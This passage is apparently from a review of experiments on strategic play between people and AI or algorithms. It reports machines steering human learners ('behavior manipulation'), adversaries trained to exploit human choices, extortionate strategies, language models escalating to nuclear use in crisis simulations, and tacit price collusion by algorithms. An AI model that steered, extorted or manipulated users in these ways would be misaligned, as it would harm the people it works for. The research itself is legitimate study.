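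The AI partners also differed in more than their ability to chat. S++ sometimes tries to exploit its partner, and GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to maximise its own score. GPT-5.2 almost never defected first and usually announced a simple rule that it then followed. People may also have become more comfortable with AI between 2019 and 2026. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same model and varying both whether people could chat with it and what they believed about their partner.

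## Can an AI steer the person who is adapting to it?

A player who commits to a way of responding changes which reply is best for the other player. With the payoffs in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, a person facing an AI that always cooperates would do best to defect in every round, while a person facing tit-for-tat does better by cooperating. Steering means choosing a way of responding so that the other player's best reply serves one's own goal. GPT-5.2's tit-for-tat steered people towards an outcome that was good for both sides, but some ways of responding benefit only the player who uses them.

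### Committing to a move or to a rule

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested three ways for a machine to adapt to people, with 20 participants for each. A version of the study appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Participants moved a cursor between −1 and 1 and tried to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar grew with their cost, which depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number, m, that the machine chose and they could not see. The machine had a cost of its own:

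Person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

Machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost is zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, while the machine's is zero when both numbers are 0, so they cannot both have what they want. Where they end up depends on what each takes as given:

- In a Nash equilibrium, each side's choice is the best reply to the other's, which it treats as fixed.
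- In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads. The leader knows that the follower will give its best reply to any move, and chooses its own move accordingly.
- In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for responding to whatever the follower does. It picks the rule under which the follower's best choice suits the leader.

For a fixed m, the person's best reply is h = m/3 − 2/15. For a fixed h, the machine's best reply is m = h. Both conditions hold only when h and m are both −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium. If the person leads, knowing that the machine will always match them, their cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2.

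The machine gains little by committing to a fixed number. If it held m at 0, its ideal value, the person would reply with h = −0.13 and the machine's cost would be 0.018. Even the best fixed number, −0.08, would leave its cost at 0.016. The machine does far better by committing to the rule m = (5/11)h. Under this rule, the person's cost becomes 0.397h² + 0.096, so the person does best by choosing h = 0. Moving to h = 0.2, for example, would raise their cost from 0.096 to 0.112. When h is 0, m is also 0, and the machine gets its ideal outcome.

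The table shows the predicted outcomes, including one that the second experiment was designed to reach. Lower costs are better.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent mutual expectations | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leads | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

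### A faster machine makes the person the leader

In the first experiment, the machine updated m 60 times a second, each time closing a fraction α of the gap between m and h. At α = 0.003, the machine takes about four seconds to close half the gap, and at α = 0.1 about a tenth of a second. Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven speeds, from no movement to an instant match.

People ended close to the Nash equilibrium when the machine held still and close to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium when it matched them instantly, because the machine's speed changed what they saw when they tried a new position. Moving the cursor from −0.2 to 0 raises the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.164 if the machine stays at −0.2, but lowers it to 0.096 if the machine follows. People see this cost as a bar, so they turn back when it grows, as it does with a slow machine, and keep going when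 it shrinks, as it does with a fast one.

When the machine adapted quickly, the person therefore had the advantage, because they could rely on it to follow. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same shift when people moved the cursor in two dimensions, with 30 participants in each version. One group also saw a map of the costs at nearby positions. The map brought people back towards the Nash equilibrium, probably because it showed the cost of each position if the machine stayed where it was. A fast machine moves in response, so the map stopped being accurate once people acted on it.

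### Modelling the person can cost the machine

In the second experiment, the machine followed the rule m = Lh and revised the slope L after every pair of 20-second trials. In one trial of each pair, it added a small constant to m. It divided the change in h by the change in m to estimate how the person responds to the machine, then chose the best L for a person who responds that way.

The machine started with L = 1. In theory, a person facing that rule lowers h by 0.2 for each unit that m rises, and the machine's best reply is L = 1.17. Under the new rule, the person lowers h by 0.35 per unit, so the machine moves to L = 1.26. The process settles at L = 1.35, where each side responds as the other expects. Economists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium.

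After ten of these revisions, both sides' rules were statistically indistinguishable from the prediction. People's cursor positions had moved towards the predicted point but stopped short of it. The shift helped the person and hurt the machine, whose predicted cost rises from 0.020 to 0.043. The machine's model of the person was accurate each time, but the machine wrongly treated the person's way of responding as fixed when each revision was about to change it.

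### Learning which rule works

In the third experiment, the machine tried two slightly different slopes in successive trials, compared its own cost in each, and moved L in the direction that lowered the cost. It did this without modeling the person. Each trial gave the person 20 seconds to adjust, so the comparison already included their reaction.

Over ten revisions, people's positions clearly moved from the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium towards the machine's optimum. The final positions and the machine's costs did not differ significantly from that optimum, but with 20 people and p-values of 0.06 and 0.07, this is weak evidence that people reached it. The person's predicted cost rises from 0.080 when they lead to 0.096 when the machine steers them, which is still below the 0.144 they would face if the machine held still at the Nash equilibrium.

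Chasnov and colleagues repeated this experiment with a different starting rule, with nine different targets for the machine, and with differently shaped cost functions. Each time, play moved towards the machine's chosen point. In his dissertation, *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, Chasnov (2024) describes the result as "behavior manipulation".

The machine could do this because it responded to the cursor immediately within a trial but kept its rule fixed long enough for the person to settle into the best reply. The second and third experiments also meet the criterion for coevolution, unlike most of the prisoner's dilemma experiments. The machine changed its rule in response to people's behavior, which changed their best reply, and they adjusted again.

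People had little chance to resist, however. They couldn't see m, were told only to keep the bar small, and received $2 regardless of how they played. Resisting would have meant accepting a taller bar for several trials in the hope of changing the machine's behavior, and nothing in the task suggested this was possible.

### Anticipating how the other side learns

An algorithm can also calculate how its moves will change a partner who learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2018 in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA). An ordinary learner improves its result against the partner's current strategy, while a LOLA learner does so against the strategy the partner will have after one more step of learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners mostly ended in mutual defection, while two LOLA learners developed something close to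 tit-for-tat.

In the cursor game, a machine can lower its cost by anticipating the person's next step. An ordinary learner stays at the Nash equilibrium because changing m alone raises its cost. Raising m from −0.20 to −0.17, for example, raises the cost from 0.0200 to 0.0205. But suppose the person then learns by shifting h against the slope of their own cost, multiplied by a learning rate of 0.5. The slope at the new point is −0.01, so h moves from −0.200 to −0.195, and the machine's cost falls to 0.0193, below its starting value. A machine that anticipates this step will therefore leave the Nash equilibrium.

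LOLA's calculation depends on knowing how the partner learns, and people may not learn the way it assumes. It assumes that the partner follows the slope of their own cost at the machine's current position. If participants in the first cursor experiment had done this, changing the machine's speed would not have changed where play settled. Chasnov and colleagues could reproduce the results in simulation only by having the simulated person try a small move, wait while the machine responded, and then compare costs. A LOLA machine built on the wrong learning rule could push people in a direction that doesn't help it.

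The system in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* avoids this problem by learning from recorded games, but all its partners were programs. The third cursor experiment is the more direct test of steering a human learner, and it succeeded without assuming any learning rule.

### Practising on a copy of human behaviour

Trying out rules on a person takes time, and the person may leave before an effective one is found. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan avoided this problem in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They recorded people's choices in a task, trained a neural network to imitate those choices, and then trained a second algorithm, the adversary, to steer that network's choices. They then used the adversary with new participants.

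In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, each of which might carry a reward. The adversary's goal was to make them prefer one of the two, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option over 100 rounds, so it could control only when the rewards appeared. If it predicted choices well, it could place the other option's rewards in rounds when the person was likely to choose the target. Those rewards would then do little to draw the person away. People chose the target about 70% of the time.

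In a second task, people had to respond to some symbols and ignore others. The adversary chose the order of the symbols and increased mistakes by almost a quarter. The third task was a trust game in which the person decided how much to invest and the adversary decided how much to return. The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to keep the two sides' earnings equal, and both succeeded. The method was the same for both, so whether it harms the person depends on the objective.

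These adversaries could react to each person's choices, but they had done all their learning about people in general beforehand, so the results show one-sided steering rather than coevolution. The approach can also fail when real people differ from the imitation. Blonski and colleagues trained their optimiser in much the same way, and people still earned more than it did when games were likely to be long.

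### How extortion works

The prisoner's dilemma makes it easier to see when people resist steering, because they can always refuse to cooperate. In the same 2012 paper as their argument about memory, Press and Dyson described strategies that tie the two players' long-run payoffs together. An extortionate strategy enforces

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

where s_X is the extortioner's average payoff, s_Y is the other player's, and χ is greater than 1. At χ = 3, whatever the person earns above the payoff for mutual defection, the extortioner earns three times as much above it.

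The strategy depends only on the last round. The next table shows a version with χ = 3 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each pair lists the program's move first.

| Last round | Program's chance of cooperating next | Change from its last move | Program's gain over P, minus 3 × person's gain over P |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 9/13 | −4/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| CD | 0 | −1 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| DC | 7/13 | +7/13 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
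| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The changes in the third column count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game, they must average zero, because the program can't keep becoming more or less cooperative forever. Every number in the last column is 13 times the number beside it, so the last column must average zero too. That is the equation above with χ = 3, and it holds however the person plays. Press and Dyson called such rules zero-determinant strategies, after the matrix algebra in their proof.

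The person can still choose how much both of them earn. If the person always defects, both get 1 point a round. Cooperating at random half the time earns the person 1.52 points and the program 2.56. Cooperating every round earns the person 1.91 and the program 3.73. A person who only wants to maximize their own points should therefore cooperate every round, even though the program earns almost twice as much.

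### People refuse, and pay for it

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a program. The researchers did not tell them that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. Thirty students faced an extortionate program, in either the version above or a milder one. The other 30 faced a generous program, which tied the two payoffs together just as firmly, but any shortfall from mutual cooperation reduced its own payoff more than the student's.

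Full cooperation was the best reply in every group, and the incentives to cooperate were similar, but the students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs it rose from 30% to 40%, but this increase was not statistically significant. A third of the students facing extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

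The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Against the stronger extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues regard this as costly punishment and suggest that a wish for fairness was an important reason for it. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

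Students who simply reciprocated, with no wish to punish, could have produced much of the same pattern. The extortionate programs opened with defection and never cooperated after mutual defection. A tit-for-tat player, who copies the opponent's last move, would sooner or later reach mutual defection with such a program and stay there, but would cooperate with a generous program in every round. The students behaved somewhat like tit-for-tat players, cooperating 81% of the time after their opponent cooperated and 22% otherwise. It is therefore hard to tell from this experiment whether they were refusing to be exploited or copying the last move.

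### When extortion does pay

Later experiments make extortion look more effective. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) also paired people with programs, but used longer games and told some participants that they were playing a computer. When the games were longer and participants knew their opponent was a computer, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one, because people eventually cooperated with both at similar rates. These conditions are closer to how people use AI, since they usually know they are dealing with a machine and may use it for months.

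In the other experiments, people were the extortioners. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts only destroyed cooperation.

Power over a partner also helps a player extort them. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partner. Those who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents a round, while their partners earned 16.1. Players in the same position who didn't extort earned 22.1. A company that can withdraw a service its users depend on has similar power, although the experiment involved only people.

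In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less from the game itself than generous ones, but a €10 bonus for outcompeting their partner more than made up the difference. Their partners resisted, which lowered their own earnings, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. An AI trained to score higher than its partner would have the same incentive as a player with the bonus, and resistance that lowers both scores would give it little reason to change.

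Resistance also works only on a partner that learns from it. A fixed program keeps extorting however much it loses, and a person who refuses to cooperate gains nothing in that game. If a company retrains the program on its earnings, extortion could become unprofitable if many users refuse, but each of them would lose by refusing, and later users would get most of the benefit.

### Settling without mutual benefit

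Play in the cursor game can settle at any of the four outcomes, and at three of them both sides could do better. At h = 0.1 and m = 0.15, for example, the person's cost is 0.071 and the machine's is 0.006, both lower than at the Nash equilibrium or the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. But play would not stay there, because if each side treats the other's move as fixed, the machine does better by lowering m to 0.1 and the person does better by moving h to −0.08.

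The exception is the machine's optimum. It is efficient in the economist's sense, because no change from there could improve the person's outcome without worsening the machine's. But the machine gets its best possible outcome, while the person does worse than they did as leader. A person who gives in to extortion settles in a similar way, earning 1.91 points a round when steady mutual cooperation would have earned 3. An observer who saw only that behaviour had stopped changing, and that the person was making the best available reply, could not tell either case from a fair agreement.

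## What makes the interaction escalate?

A person who keeps refusing to cooperate with an extortionate partner lowers both players' scores, but the prisoner's dilemma limits the damage because it has no move worse than defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players' combined score is lowest when both defect, at 2 points a round. Retaliation can bring them to that point and keep them there, whether it began with a deliberate defection or a mistake.

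Two other processes can keep escalating even when the moves and payoffs stay the same. In a contest of endurance, both sides lose something in every round they stay in, and the prize goes to whoever stays longer, so their total losses have no upper limit. In a contest of prediction, each side wins by guessing the other's next move. The stakes of each round are fixed, but each side has a reason to look for a more elaborate way of guessing than the other uses.

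### Rewarding the lead

Players cannot sustain cooperation when each player's reward is their own payoff minus the other player's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection then both give each player 0, while defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 5 and the cooperator −5. The two rewards always add up to zero, so the players have nothing to gain jointly. The equilibrium threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), becomes (5 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 1. The continuation probability, δ, is below 1 in any game with a chance of ending, so it can never reach this threshold. The same is true for any prisoner's dilemma, because R and P both become zero.

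A player may also care only partly about being ahead. If the player's reward is their own payoff minus w times the other player's, the threshold for these payoffs is (2 + 3w)/(4 + w).

| w | Reward when both cooperate | Reward when both defect | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.96 |
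| 1 | 0 | 0 | None |

In the prisoner's dilemma, wanting to outscore the other agent leads only to constant defection, as it did for most of the language models that Pal and colleagues instructed to do so. It can do more damage in a game that allows increasingly forceful moves. Suppose each side chooses a level of force from 0 to 10. It gains a point for each level it is above the other side, loses a point for each level it is below, and also loses half a point for each level of force it chooses. Going up one level always improves a side's score by half a point, so both sides choose 10 and lose 5 points each.

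In this game, neither side is responding to the other, because each would choose 10 even against a completely peaceful opponent. Escalation requires one side's hostility to increase the other's, so extreme moves alone don't show it.

### How often a fight starts

The Hawk-Dove game, a model from evolutionary biology, shows how the potential losses from a fight can deter both sides from fighting. Two players want a prize worth V. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove gives way to a Hawk and shares with another Dove. When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. The table uses V = 4 and C = 10.

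| | Partner plays Hawk | Partner plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3, −3 | 4, 0 |
| **Dove** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

If C were smaller than V, Hawk would be the better choice whatever the partner did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. When C is larger, the best reply to a Hawk is to give way, and the best reply to a Dove is to fight. If p is the chance that the partner plays Hawk, the two choices earn the same when

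p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

This simplifies to p = V/C, or 40% in the example. Both players then fight in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of meetings, and each earns 1.2 points on average, compared with 2 if neither ever fought. Doubling C to 20 halves the share of Hawks and cuts fights to 4% of meetings.

Two players who meet repeatedly can also settle into a pattern where one always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove. Neither gains by switching, and they stop fighting, but the Hawk player gets the whole prize every time.

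### How long it lasts

In Hawk-Dove, a fight is a single event with a fixed cost. The war of attrition lets it continue. Both players pay c for every minute they stay, and the first to leave loses the prize. Staying for a short extra time dt costs c·dt. If the other player leaves at a rate of h per minute, that extra time wins the prize with probability h·dt, which is worth V·h·dt. Staying and leaving are equally good when

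h = c/V

If both players leave at this rate, neither can do better by changing strategy. The time a player is prepared to wait then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance of being prepared to wait at least t minutes is e^(−ct/V).

If the prize is 10 points and each player spends 1 point for every minute they stay, each would hold out for ten minutes on average. The contest ends when either player leaves, so it lasts five minutes on average. Each player therefore spends an average of 5 points, which is what an even chance of winning 10 is worth, and together they spend as much as the prize is worth. In 37% of contests, the two players together spend more than 10 points, and in 14% each player spends more than 10.

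A player who has already spent 10 points isn't necessarily making a mistake by staying, because those points can't be recovered and the next minute offers the same odds as the first. Losses therefore keep growing even though neither side becomes more aggressive. This would be escalation in the stricter sense only if past spending made each side more determined to win, which is possible for people but is not part of the model.

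### An opponent that may not pay

Both models assume that each side is harmed by its own fighting, which is doubtful for an AI. A language model doesn't get tired, and losing points doesn't harm it. The company that runs it pays for the computing, but that cost affects the AI's choices only if it has been trained or instructed to take the cost into account.

Suppose the AI loses only 2 points when it loses a fight, while the person still loses 10. With V = 4, fighting a Hawk earns the AI (4 − 2)/2 = 1, instead of the 0 it would get by giving way, so it always fights. The person's best reply is to give way every time. In the war of attrition, an AI that loses nothing by waiting never has a reason to leave, and a person who realises this should quit immediately. In both models, the two would then avoid a fight, but the person would lose the prize.

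The prediction is less clear if the AI has a small cost. Suppose the prize is worth 10 points to both, and each minute costs the person 1 point and the AI 0.1. In one equilibrium, the person leaves at once. In another, waiting times are random, and each side leaves at a rate that makes the other indifferent between staying and leaving, so the AI leaves at 10% a minute and the person at 1%. The person would hold out ten times as long despite having higher costs, which makes this equilibrium hard to believe as a forecast. Both models also assume that the players know each other's costs and how much each values the prize, which people usually can't find out about an AI.

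Experiments could help explain escalation, but few are available. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. It reports no published comparison for all-pay auctions or Tullock contests, two games that resemble the war of attrition because losers also pay.

### Learning to outguess the other side

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player uses fictitious play with a learning rate of 0.2 and currently puts the chance that the opponent will show heads at 0.6. The first player therefore shows heads. An opponent who understands this shows tails and wins, and the estimate falls to 0.48. The first player now shows tails, so the opponent shows heads and wins again. The opponent can win every round this way by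 working out how their own past moves affect the first player's beliefs.

The winning moves alternate between heads and tails, so a player who looks for patterns could beat the opponent until the opponent finds a less obvious pattern. Longer patterns require more memory, because one past round has four possible outcomes, two rounds have 16, and three have 64. The contest ends if either player chooses at random with equal probability, because no prediction method can then win more than half the time.

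In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had 76 people play 100 rounds of a competitive game of this kind against each of two learning algorithms. One used fictitious play, and the other used the "Influence model", which, like the second player in the example, also accounts for how its own past moves affect the opponent. Participants knew they were facing a computer that adapted to their choices.

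The two roles in the game have the same expected payoff in equilibrium, but Player 2's is harder to play well. Player 1 should choose the action with the highest possible payoff in two thirds of rounds, so favoring it is a reasonable start. Player 2 should choose the action with their highest possible payoff in only a third of rounds and has to resist favoring it. In an earlier experiment in which 64 people played each other, those playing as Player 2 chose that action in 45 to 48% of rounds, and only 15% of them earned more than their opponents.

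To measure how people learned, Griessinger and colleagues found the algorithm that best matched each person's choices. The Influence model was the best match for most of the 64 people who played each other, while learning from rewards alone was the best match for fewer than 10%. The proportions were similar among those who played the algorithms. Most people therefore already used beliefs about their opponent. The researchers did not track when any individual switched from learning from rewards to using beliefs, so the idea that good play requires this switch is based on comparisons between people.

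Some people changed their approach to suit the opponent. When the algorithm changed, 43% of Player 1s switched between a simpler and a more sophisticated way of learning, compared with 16% of Player 2s. Player 1s also earned less against the more sophisticated algorithm, while the choice of algorithm made no difference to Player 2s' earnings. In the earlier experiment, Player 2s who used more sophisticated learning lost by smaller margins but didn't earn significantly more points.

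Both sides adapted in the games with algorithms, but they could not get into an arms race because each algorithm updated its predictions about the person using the same method throughout. A person who found a way to beat that method would not face a better one in the next round. To test whether the contest keeps escalating, an experimenter would need an algorithm that can also change how it predicts.

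People may start a contest at a higher level of reasoning when they know they are facing an AI. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* describes an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) in which people played a guessing game. The winner was whoever came closest to a fixed fraction of the average guess. Participants chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against people. Lower numbers usually reflect more steps of reasoning about what others will choose, but they could also mean that people expected the models to choose low numbers.

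### Language models in simulated crises

Games about international crises offer a wider range of hostile moves. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each of the 21 games matched a model against another model or a copy of itself. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

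At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other reduced its level of force only 25% of the time.

The rate of nuclear use is weaker evidence of escalation than it seems, because long games give the models many opportunities to launch a nuclear attack. These games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear attack, 96% of games would include at least one, even if neither side ever responded to the other. The 25% figure is more informative because it concerns responses, but researchers would have to compare it with what happened after milder moves to show that nuclear moves provoked those responses.

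The scoring also encouraged high levels of force. On each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the stronger action, in proportion to the difference in strength, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was the other's loss, so the models were competing for a relative reward. High levels of force also damaged a side's own military, but a model that made concessions would generally have lost territory. Payne suggests that training may have made models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation, but the scoring gave them a simpler reason not to concede.

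Scoring can't fully explain the escalation, because different models played the same scenario very differently. In a crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening strategic nuclear attack, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The GPT-5.2 game was the only one of the 21 without nuclear use.

GPT-5.2's behavior also changed with the scenario. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. A known ending removes the threat of later punishment in repeated games, and here it also made a losing position final. But the games with deadlines also had different stories about the crisis, so the deadlines may not have been the cause. The same model cooperated readily with people in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, which had much milder moves and no winner.

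*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes AI-only games between two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. The models could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. At first they also set their own goals, and they found ways out of the crisis. They did so again after the researchers gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side received the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

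This suggests that the goal matters more than the available weapons, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and the freedom to write moves, and they say they don't know which difference mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model and varying each factor separately.

Older models escalated as well. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), that tested five language models in simulations of a 14-day crisis, in which AI agents responded to one another's moves. All five escalated at first, and their decisions to escalate followed no predictable pattern.

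A model's choice can also vary from one attempt to the next. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for single decisions in crises described in writing, with no opponent to respond. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers were to threaten or use nuclear weapons. When the researchers asked each question five times, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions about escalation. A single game between two models may therefore be a poor guide to how the next would go.

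### Crisis games with people

Games between AI systems don't show how a person would respond to an AI, or how the AI would respond to that person. A person might back down where a second model would retaliate, or the other way round. Using a model to imitate the person doesn't solve the problem. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models that simulated teams of experts in the same US–China crisis. The models matched the experts on about half of the 21 possible actions but were sometimes more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" didn't significantly change their choices.

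The experts and the models never played each other, and their actions in the first half of the game did not affect the second half. So the study can compare how aggressive the two groups were, but it can't show escalation.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a five-turn wargame in which 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced ChatGPT, which played Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters. When Norway tried to board it, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, and released staged footage that presented Norway as the aggressor. Some of the human players still wanted to be assertive, while others now urged restraint.

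The AI kept up the pressure throughout but never made a nuclear threat or started open conflict. Its prompt included a penalty for escalation, so this restraint may reflect the instructions rather than the model's own tendencies. Participants also thought that the AI sometimes increased the pressure regardless of what NATO did. The exercise couldn't test this because it had no second version in which the NATO players acted differently. An experimenter could test it by saving the AI's position before a NATO move and continuing from there several times with the move and several times without it.

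## What happens when people and pricing algorithms compete?

A person and a pricing algorithm can reach a cooperative equilibrium that harms people outside the game, because sellers who hold back from cutting prices gain at their customers' expense. In an international crisis, by contrast, nearly everyone is better off if both sides hold back.

Werner (2025) studied a simple laboratory market of this kind in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*. In each round, 60 simulated buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 4 points for it. The sellers have no costs, and each chooses a whole-number price from 0 to 5 without seeing the others' choices. The cheapest seller gets all the buyers, and sellers who tie for the lowest price split them equally. The table shows the payoffs for two sellers who charge either 4 or 3.

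| | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 4** | 120, 120 | 0, 180 |
| **Charge 3** | 180, 0 | 90, 90 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 180, R = 120, P = 90 and S = 0. If both sellers charge 3, either could earn 120 instead of 90 by cutting its price to 2, so competition can push prices even lower. Werner uses a price of 1 as the competitive benchmark. At that price, buyers pay the sellers 60 points in total, compared with 240 when both charge 4.

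### A price cut and its punishment

Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement by punishing price cuts. Economists call this tacit collusion. The algorithm in Werner's experiment charges 4 if every seller charged 4 or every seller charged 1 in the last round. Otherwise it charges 1. This is a version of win-stay, lose-shift. Suppose a person facing this algorithm cuts their price once, in round 2.

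| Round | Person's price | Algorithm's price | Person earns | Algorithm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 120 | 120 |

The cut gains 60 points in round 2 and loses 90 in round 3. It doesn't pay as long as

120 + 120δ ≥ 180 + 30δ, or δ ≥ 2/3

In the experiment, δ was 0.95. A person who repeats the price cut every second round averages 105 points instead of 120 and leaves the algorithm with 15. Buyers benefit because the lowest price alternates between 3 and 1 instead of staying at 4.

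Going back to 4 straight after the cut would not restore cooperation. The algorithm charges 1 in that round, takes all the buyers, and keeps charging 1 until the person also charges 1, so raising the price prolongs the punishment.

### Can algorithms learn to collude?

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that Q-learning algorithms can learn to collude by trial and error. In simulated markets, the algorithms had no instructions to collude and could not communicate, yet they typically settled on prices somewhat below a monopolist's but well above the competitive level. If one algorithm cut its price, the others punished it by temporarily lowering theirs, then gradually returned to high prices. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

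High prices alone would not have shown that the algorithms were colluding. In earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak, short-sighted algorithms with no memory kept supply even lower than those that could remember past play. Without memory, they couldn't have been punishing rivals for past behavior, so they may have failed to learn the most profitable strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined their own algorithms' strategies as well as the prices.

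The main dispute is about how quickly the algorithms learn to collude. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, although prices began to rise much earlier. A seller that changed its price every hour would need more than 11 years to complete 100,000 rounds. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, conclude that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective".

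Other simulations support the basic finding, within limits. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had Q-learners take turns setting prices. They could reach collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly ended up in price cycles, though still above the competitive level.

A company can avoid the long wait by training its algorithm in a simulation before using it, as Werner did. But the algorithm may learn a strategy that works only against its training partner.

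### How prices change with the number of algorithms

Werner trained Q-learning algorithms against one another under many settings, then selected one for the experiment that was profitable, hard for its training partners to exploit, and able to resume cooperation after a price cut. The algorithm did not keep learning once people started playing, so only the people could adapt.

The 313 participants knew which sellers used an algorithm but not how it worked. The algorithm's profits went to another participant, so undercutting it cost someone money. Each person played three games, with 53 rounds in total. The table shows averages of the market price, which is the lowest price on offer. The figures for markets without people come from simulations of the trained algorithms.

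| Algorithms in the market | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | – | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm made no significant difference to the price, but replacing both raised it almost to the maximum. With three sellers, a single algorithm seems to have lowered the price (p = 0.07), and a second raised it again.

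Experience made people better at colluding. Between the first game and the third, the average price rose from 2.14 to 2.84 when two people played and from 1.57 to 2.40 when three played. By then, three people charged about as much as three algorithms, but two people still charged much less than two algorithms.

Werner estimates that in the last game, 61% of people facing one algorithm always charged 4, and 29% exploited it by cutting the price every second round. Against two algorithms, 48% always charged 4 and 29% exploited them. Exploitation is a mistake against one algorithm but not against two, where cooperating earns each seller only 80 points a round, while exploiting alternates between 180 and 20 and averages 100. People therefore don't seem to have exploited the algorithms more when doing so earned more, although these estimates come from only 32 people facing one algorithm and 21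 facing two.

Prices were lowest when two people competed with one algorithm. Once any seller had cut the price, the algorithm would return to a price of 4 only after all three sellers had charged 1 in the same round. Both people then had to return to 4 with it. Most groups never completed both steps.

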